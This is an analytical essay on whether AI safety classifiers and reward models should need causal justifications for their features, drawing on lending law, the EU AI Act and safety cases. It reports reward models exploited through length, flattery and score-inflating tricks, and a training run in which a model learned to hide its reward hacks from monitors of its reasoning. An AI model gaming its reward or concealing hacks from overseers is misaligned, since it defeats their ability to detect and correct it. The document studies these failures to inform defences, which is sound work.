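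Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict, while others saw the full rule. The table gives the typical difference between the actual and correct payments under each rule, across all the characteristics the app was meant to predict.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule. The standard rule was slightly more accurate in weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour, so an ordinary held-out test would have led to choosing the wrong rule.

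Calling more people doesn't make anyone rich, so a rule that allowed only causes would have left the app with almost nothing to use. Björkegren and colleagues criticise such restrictions for treating every permitted feature as impossible to fake and every excluded one as effortless to fake, when most behaviours lie in between. They would ask developers how hard a feature is to fake, not why it predicts the target. But their model leaves out the benefit of rewarding a true cause, which matters here. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), points out that such rewards can be useful, as when an exam gets students to study.

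Measuring these costs took weeks of experiments. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues instead asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The survey answers recovered about four-fifths of the predicted benefit for the income rule, but none for a rule that predicted intelligence.

A language model in training is closer to the participants who saw the rule. Those who didn't see it had one week to guess it and often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. In reinforcement learning, a very large number of the model's answers are scored, so training can find what raises the score even if nobody discloses the rule.

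Collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model may not fix this. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated refitting of a standard rule, with numbers chosen to make gaming harmful. The rule's average squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting it to the new behaviour cut the error to about 1,500, but the next refit brought it back to 4,200, and the error was still rising and falling after 1,000 rounds. The rule that anticipated gaming had an error of about 7. Refitting can work under other conditions, but in this simulation the rule always looked accurate on the latest data just before it failed.

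### Paying for quality and getting length

An invented example shows how much quality a flawed score can lose. Suppose a reward model's score is

score = quality + length

and that quality and length are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal is 2.51 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Quality and length contribute equally, so the winner's quality is only 1.77. If the developer had scored quality alone, it would have been 2.51.

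Reducing the weight on length quickly improves the winner's quality, which is 2.51/√(1 + w²) for a weight of w. The quality is 2.24 when w is 0.5 and 2.50 when w is 0.1. A small dependence on length is therefore almost harmless in best-of-100 selection, where the developer can choose only among answers the model already writes.

Rare features behave differently. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score but nothing to its quality, such as a confident remark that an expert has checked the answer. The table shows the average quality of the winning answer.

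| Answers to choose from | Score = quality | Score = quality + length | Same, with the rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.78 |

Among 1,000 answers, at least one almost always contains the trick and is selected, so a wider search gives a worse answer. A held-out test would barely detect the problem, because only about 1% of random pairs include an answer with the trick. Fixing it would barely change test accuracy in either direction, so the test result would give the developer no reason to try.

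Reinforcement learning can also move the model away from the answers it used to write. Suppose the developer subtracts a drift penalty of strength λ. If a feature has weight w in the score and variance v among the original answers, training to the optimum in this example raises its average by

wv/λ

This has the same form as the Kenyan formula, with λ/v in place of the cost of changing the feature. Quality and length rise by equal amounts if their initial variances are equal. If length has a variance of 9 and quality a variance of 1, length rises nine times as much. So a developer could get an early estimate of what training will exploit by measuring how much each feature already varies, before explaining any of them.

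The formula also assumes that quality can keep rising. In practice, a model's knowledge limits how well it can write, but it can nearly always add another paragraph. Once quality stops rising, every further gain in the score comes from length, even if length has a small weight.

In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that most of the rise in reward during the training of early systems came from longer answers. They also found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement in the trained models. This second finding is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may also have favoured long answers.

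### A cause of the rating or a cause of quality?

Whether length is a shortcut depends on the prediction target, which for a reward model is the answer a rater picks. If raters pick longer answers because they are longer, length is a causal feature of that target. Flattery is a clearer case. Suppose a user wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and rates an answer that agrees above one that corrects the mistake. A developer could test this by adding agreement to randomly chosen answers, and would find that it raises ratings. That is level 5 evidence (evidence from intervention), and the link might well stay the same across countries and years.

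A rule that required only a causal rationale would therefore allow a reward model to use flattery as a feature. The problem is the target, as in the hiring example, where biased supervisors supplied the ratings. To exclude flattery, the rule would have to define the target as quality and treat ratings only as a measurement of it. The developer would then need measurement evidence (level 3) for the ratings, such as whether raters still prefer an answer after learning the facts.

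Unlike flattery, length can be a real part of quality. A proof may be longer because it includes a step that a shorter one skipped. Removing all sensitivity to length could make the reward model worse at recognising complete answers, much as dropping the breathing test made the causal predictor of lung damage less accurate in ordinary conditions.

### Training on edited answers

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to build the distinction between quality and features that only resemble it into the training data. They divide an answer's properties into causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the causal attributes for a task, then creates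 two kinds of training pairs.

A language model makes the first kind by rewriting an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute while changing as little else as possible. It might replace a correct date in a history answer with a wrong one. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

The second kind teaches the reward model what to ignore. Each example attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. A long and a short answer about the French Revolution are equally useless to someone who asked how to repair a bicycle. The best fit to a tie is a score difference of zero, so if the model scores the long answer higher, training pushes the two scores together. Rewriting an answer to be clearer may also make it longer, and reusing the rewritten pairs under unrelated questions helps to separate clarity from length.

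The researchers keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. They never have to list the spurious attributes, which helps because a developer can't list shortcuts that nobody has found yet. But they rely on a language model to list what makes an answer good. That list is a level 2 rationale (plausible link), and if it includes a confident tone, the method will train the reward model to score confident answers higher. The tie labels can also be wrong, because an answer that insults the reader is worse than a polite one whatever the question was.

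That flaw does not seem to have hurt Crome's performance much. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in the safety category and 7.2% in reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also used it for best-of-N selection on three benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and it did better than the standard methods across different values of N. They take this as evidence that it resists rare spurious features, like the trick in the invented example, which tend to appear when N is large.

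Best-of-N selection is a fairly good test of a reward model because it applies some optimization pressure to the score. But it only chooses among answers that an existing model would write. Reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common, so better results from best-of-N selection do not establish that training a language model on the score would improve it.

A developer might get some of the same protection from a larger reward model and more comparisons. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human raters, had it label comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the stand-in's score rose and then fell. The score rose further with larger reward models and more data, although none of those models had been given causal information. But the experiment treated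 the stand-in's scores as the truth, so it could not show whether size protects against mistakes that human raters make. If people reward flattery, a larger model trained on their choices will probably reproduce that preference more accurately.

Crome and a larger reward model address different failures. A larger model and more data reduce errors in predicting the raters' judgments, while Crome's edited answers can override those judgments where they conflict with its list of attributes. Crome's approach is closer to the purpose of a causal rationale, but it depends on the list being right.

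### Training pressure on written reasoning

A training signal can also destroy evidence that a developer relies on. If training penalises a model for writing about its reward hacks, the model can keep hacking and avoid the penalty by not mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

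A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks and the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would then have grown from 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell from 89 to about 80.

In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the change.

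A model's mention of a hack is more like a symptom of the hack, as extra heartbeats were in the arrhythmia trial, and does not cause it. A penalty can suppress the mention without affecting the hack, so the feature can be sound in a classifier that only monitors a model but harmful in the score used to train the model.

A stated causal position (level 4) would have made that difference clear in advance. The position would be that a plan to hack produces both the mention and the hack, and that the link will hold only while nothing rewards the model for hiding the plan. Developers would also have known to compare the hacks a model mentions with the hacks found in its solutions. Google could detect the silent hacks because it could look for them without relying on the reasoning.

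## Which reasons for the requirement carry over to AI models, and what form could a rule take?

Regulators of employers, lenders and insurers wanted predictors to stay reliable when conditions changed. They also wanted to expose discrimination, give people reasons they could contest or act on, and let the public object to unfair grounds for a decision. All these aims also make sense for safety classifiers and reward models, but explaining features serves some of them much better than others.

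### Reliability when conditions change

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The only supplier sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Shoe colour therefore predicts speed in any held-out sample of runners, but it will stop predicting speed if a second supplier offers every size in both colours. Some people conclude from cases like this that decision-makers have a duty to use only criteria that cause the outcome.

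A harm probe that has learned the phrasing of its training prompts has the same weakness as the coach's method. Conditions also change faster for a safety classifier than for most lenders, because some users deliberately search for wording that it misses. When developers train a language model on a reward model's score, the training itself changes the kind of text that the reward model has to score.

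However, AI developers can often test how a model handles a change in its inputs before the change happens. A bank may wait two years to see who defaults, but an AI company can translate, reword or lengthen thousands of harmful requests in a day and count how many its classifier misses. It knows the right answers because the original requests were harmful. This makes a causal rationale less necessary than in lending, at least for classifiers that read requests.

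Detecting dishonesty in a capable model is harder. Developers may never find out which of its statements were lies, so they can't count the lies a detector missed. They have to test the detector on artificial lies and argue that it will work on real ones. A rationale is most valuable here because it has to provide some of the evidence that lenders would get from later outcomes.

### Exposing discrimination

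In 1976 the US Senate expected that lenders who had to explain their refusals would discriminate less. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites an officer of one lender who thinks the requirement works because developers have to ask whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. It also cites analysts who doubt that the explanations are of much practical use to applicants.

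That pressure on developers depends on features having names. A list of directions in a neural network would embarrass nobody.

Developers can compare errors between groups without naming any features. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets labeled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Developers can also write the same request or answer in two dialects and check whether a safety classifier or reward model scores both versions the same.

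Comparing error rates among real users requires data about their ethnicity or other protected characteristics, which European privacy law restricts. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), says this year's amendments to the Act extend the legal basis for some of this processing. Equal error rates don't show that a decision is justified, though. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that companies can equalise their decisions between groups without showing that they should be making them at all.

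### What a blocked or banned user is owed

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a complex statistical model to identify poor teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of the model's scores, and nobody could tell them why. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid. Without explanations, people can't have an informed say in the rules, plan their lives around them or challenge mistakes.

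Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. The first is the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how someone applied it. The second is what generally brings about the outcome the institution wants. For example, a rejected borrower should learn what helps people repay loans. This information is about borrowers rather than the inner workings of the lender's model, and it encourages applicants to become more likely to repay instead of just appearing so.

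The argument also gives some support to requiring a rationale for individual features. Suppose an employer rejects a woman because of her credit score. If she learns only that the score counted against her, she may not know what to object to, but if she is told that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, she can reply that it is a poor one. She therefore needs to know why the employer thinks the feature is relevant, which is a plausible link (level 2). An expert acting for her could then ask for measurement evidence (level 3).

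To limit the burden, Vredenburgh would let institutions describe their rules at a high level, even if a more complex model makes the decisions, and would give people free access to experts who can help them. *No right to an explanation* argues, against Vredenburgh, that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation no such right exists. Someone who accepts that argument could still support an appeals process because it corrects errors.

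Even accurate safety classifiers wrongly flag many harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests are harmless. Having a causal rationale for every feature would not change that proportion.

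Courts have had a related problem with the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk posed by people awaiting trial. Wang and colleagues report that its developers used data on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

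How much explanation a company owes its users depends on what it does with a flag. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues argue that a decision needs more justification if a government makes it, people have no alternative, the consequences are severe, or it imposes a burden instead of allocating an opportunity. Vredenburgh also considers the stakes and whether the decision distributes harms or benefits. The table applies these considerations to three responses to a flag.

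| Company's response | Likely effect on an innocent user | What the user could reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one request | A programmer has to reword a question | A short notice |
| Closes the account | A freelancer loses a tool and saved work, but can try a competitor | The rule, the conversation that broke it, and an appeal to a person |
| Reports the user to the police | An investigation | All of the above, free expert help, and no reliance on a flag that nobody can explain |

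A single refusal resembles a bank's check for credit-card fraud, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat as a low-stakes exception. An American customer's liability is usually capped at $50, so the bank bears most of the cost of its errors. An account ban would be more serious if the main AI companies shared a classifier or a list of banned users, because the freelancer could not switch from one to another.

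An explanation can also help attackers. If a company tells users that its classifier reacts to a certain phrase, an attacker can remove the phrase and send an equally harmful request. The company can avoid this by telling the user which rule they broke and where, and explaining the classifier's features only to an auditor.

These claims belong to people, so they don't apply to every safety classifier. A lie-detection probe evaluates a model, and a reward model scores a model's answers. Neither is used to refuse someone a loan or close an account, although a company might use the same technology to do so.

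### A public say over the target

Kesari and Verstraete think the real value behind the "nexus" tests in lending is social oversight, the chance to accept or reject the story behind each variable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how machine learning shifts that debate. Officials who write rules by hand argue about which criteria should count and how much, but when they fit a model, they argue mostly about what it should predict, since the data determine the weights.

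A safety classifier's target usually comes from a written policy on harmful requests and the labels people assign under it. A reward model's target comes from raters' choices or a written set of principles. The public can debate whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, or whether a polite answer is better than a blunt one, without knowing anything about the features inside either model.

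They still need evidence that the model follows the published policy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of software that learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. It may reproduce the marks well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, but it would not detect that an essay was illogical or untrue. A reward model that favours long answers has the same fault, and its score can make the preference look objective.

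Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimisation for systems in which a machine-learned prediction of someone's future determines a decision about that person. They would classify systems that copy human judgments, such as the essay grader and presumably most harm classifiers, as automated judgment instead. A system that predicted which users would later commit violence would be predictive optimisation, and Wang and colleagues would expect its developer to answer 27 questions about possible flaws before using it.

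A reward model influences the answers that every user of the trained model receives, even though it doesn't reject anyone's application, so these users share an interest in knowing what it rewards. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people must be able to know and challenge how those who govern them use their power. If companies that train widely used models have this kind of power, they should at least publish their raters' instructions.

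Publication might not be enough. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writing on algorithmic legitimacy, including work by Wang and by Barocas, for largely ignoring what political philosophers have written about the concept. Philosophers ask, among other things, who has the right to decide. A company could explain its classifier perfectly and still be enforcing a policy it had no right to set alone.

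### What current AI law requires

The EU AI Act contains the closest thing to a rationale requirement. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit, must prepare the technical documentation set out in *Annex IV*. This must cover what the system optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, and "the rationale and assumptions made" for key design choices. Developers must also document how they selected and labelled their data, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and how they will monitor it in use.

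The annex doesn't mention causes. A regulator could still read the phrase about parameters as a request to explain each input, though an input can be relevant to a prediction without anyone knowing why. In a neural network, "parameters" usually means millions or billions of fitted weights, which nobody could justify one by one. A chatbot's harm filter is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a company could bring one under these rules by using it, for example, to screen job applicants.

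The duty has not started, even for the systems it covers. The EU postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date for high-risk systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by the trade association Leaseurope.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets someone seriously harmed by a high-risk system's output ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, says these explanations must give people enough information to challenge the decision.

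European privacy law already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling requires a description of how the predictor used the data, but not an explanation of why the data predict payment.

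The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) repeats the wording about the rationale for key design choices and the relevance of parameters. A developer would probably have to explain why it trained the model with a reward model, but not justify the reward model's features. Companies can follow the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet these duties.

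The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to developers of the most capable models, goes further. A company that signs it agrees to justify why a model's risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles a stated causal position (level 4), except that it applies to the whole model. The company also agrees to make its safeguards robust against people who try to defeat them, which in practice requires adversarial testing.

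California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents. If a company uses a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons, its framework should cover how it judges whether such safeguards are adequate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, but neither law requires developers to give a rationale for a classifier's features.

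US bank supervisors have left the question even more open, because the OCC's April 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Safety cases

The established practice closest to a causal rationale is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have been adapting them to AI since about 2024. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels.

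Suppose a company claims that people cannot use its model to get significant help with breaking into computers. Part of the safety case might look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier catches 95% of hacking requests | Tests on requests left out of its training | New kinds of request |
| It responds to what a request asks for, not how the user phrases it | Tests on reworded requests and on harmless requests with alarming words | A style or language that nobody tested |
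| It works on long prompts | Tests on requests hidden in up to a million tokens of code | A new model that accepts longer prompts |
| Staff review flagged accounts within a day | Records of past reviews | More flags than the staff can handle |

The second claim is a rationale for what the classifier has learned, and the company needs it only because its argument depends on the classifier. If tests showed that the model could not write working attack code, the company could leave the classifier out of the argument and would not have to explain its features. A safety case therefore requires more explanation of a component when more of the argument depends on it, while a uniform rule about features would not make that adjustment.

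Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI company with a popular product and no serious incidents so far could easily make the same assumption.

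### Four possible rules

A government could regulate safety classifiers and reward models by requiring only accuracy tests. It could instead require tests under named distribution shifts, or a documented rationale with testable predictions. The strictest option would be to ban features that have no rationale.

Accuracy tests are easy to run, and outsiders can repeat them. They also leave developers free to use any features that work, which matters because the best detectors often have features that nobody can name. But a rule that required only accuracy tests would have approved the harm probes that missed most of the harmful prompts in new collections. For a reward model, a rare trick that training could later make common would barely change the measured accuracy.

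A rule about named shifts would require the developer of a hacking classifier to test it on long prompts, other languages, reworded requests and datasets from other sources. For a reward model, the developer would train a language model on its score and have independent judges check whether the answers improved. These tests would catch most of the failures that researchers have documented so far, without requiring a theory of why the model works.

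The difficulty is deciding which shifts to name. A published list goes out of date, and developers may train their classifiers to pass exactly those tests. Regulators could keep some tests secret, but they can't test for a shift that nobody has thought of.

A documented rationale can help developers identify tests missing from the list, as it could have done for the probes that averaged scores over long prompts. It also gives them something to monitor afterwards. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers a possible starting point. It provides a series of questions, drawn from the social science of measurement, that developers would use to examine and document whether a prediction task and its data are suitable.

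A developer could satisfy such a rule with predictions that are sure to come true. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require predictions, recorded in advance, that would fail if the classifier relied on a likely shortcut. Judging whether predictions meet that standard takes skilled people, whom a small developer or a regulator may not have.

A ban on features that lack a causal rationale can take effect before anyone is harmed. Under testing rules, a developer can use a feature until someone finds a test it fails, whereas a ban makes the developer justify the feature first. Wang and colleagues favour putting the burden of proof on the developer, partly because critics otherwise have to show repeatedly that such systems don't work. They cite a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Many of those decisions used incorrect data, and the parents had no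 way to correct them. Vredenburgh would similarly rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, if the people affected have no chance to understand how to comply.

That argument is much stronger for a welfare office than for a lie detector inside an AI company. A ban would probably exclude the best probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, but the language model it monitors would keep running on features that are just as unexplained. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. A ban would also give developers a strong incentive to invent rationales.

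### How likely must a shift be?

Invented numbers can show when a restriction is worth its cost. Suppose an unrestricted classifier catches 95 of every 100 harmful requests in normal conditions but only 60 after a shift. A classifier restricted to features with a rationale always catches 90. If p is the chance of a shift, the unrestricted classifier catches on average

95(1 − p) + 60p = 95 − 35p

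This is less than 90 only if p is greater than 5/35, or 1 in 7. The restriction means 5 fewer catches in normal conditions but 30 more after a shift, so it can be worthwhile even if a shift is fairly unlikely. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | The restricted classifier is better if the chance of a shift exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original example | 1 in 7 |
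| The restricted classifier always catches 85, not 90 | 2 in 7 |
| The restricted classifier also gets worse after a shift, catching 70 | 1 in 3 |
| The developer notices the shift and repairs the unrestricted classifier a quarter of the way through the period | 4 in 7 |
| The damage grows with the square of the number of requests missed | 1 in 21 |

In the repair example, the unrestricted classifier catches 35 fewer requests per 100 for only a quarter of the period, so its average is 95 − 8.75p. In the last row, damage is the square of the number of missed requests. The unrestricted classifier misses 5 requests normally and 40 after a shift, which gives damage of 25 and 1,600, while the restricted classifier always misses 10, which gives damage of 100. Damage might grow this way if attackers shared the methods that worked, or if several pieces of dangerous information were more useful together.

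The assumption that the restricted classifier stays at 90 is optimistic. In Nastl and Hardt's comparisons on tabular data, predictors limited to causes usually lost at least as much accuracy in new domains as predictors with all features. A developer would need to measure both classifiers under realistic shifts before relying on any of these thresholds.

The chance of a shift also depends on the predictor and who can probe it. Attackers look for weaknesses, so a classifier with an easily found shortcut may face a shift almost as soon as the company releases it. An internal monitor that outsiders cannot probe may face shifts much less often, though each new version of the monitored model could bring one.

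A developer could run both classifiers and flag any request that either one flags. The pair would catch at least 95 of every 100 harmful requests normally and at least 90 after a shift. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the pair would wrongly flag at most 2%. The developer would also have to pay to run two classifiers instead of one. A ban on unexplained features would rule out this arrangement.
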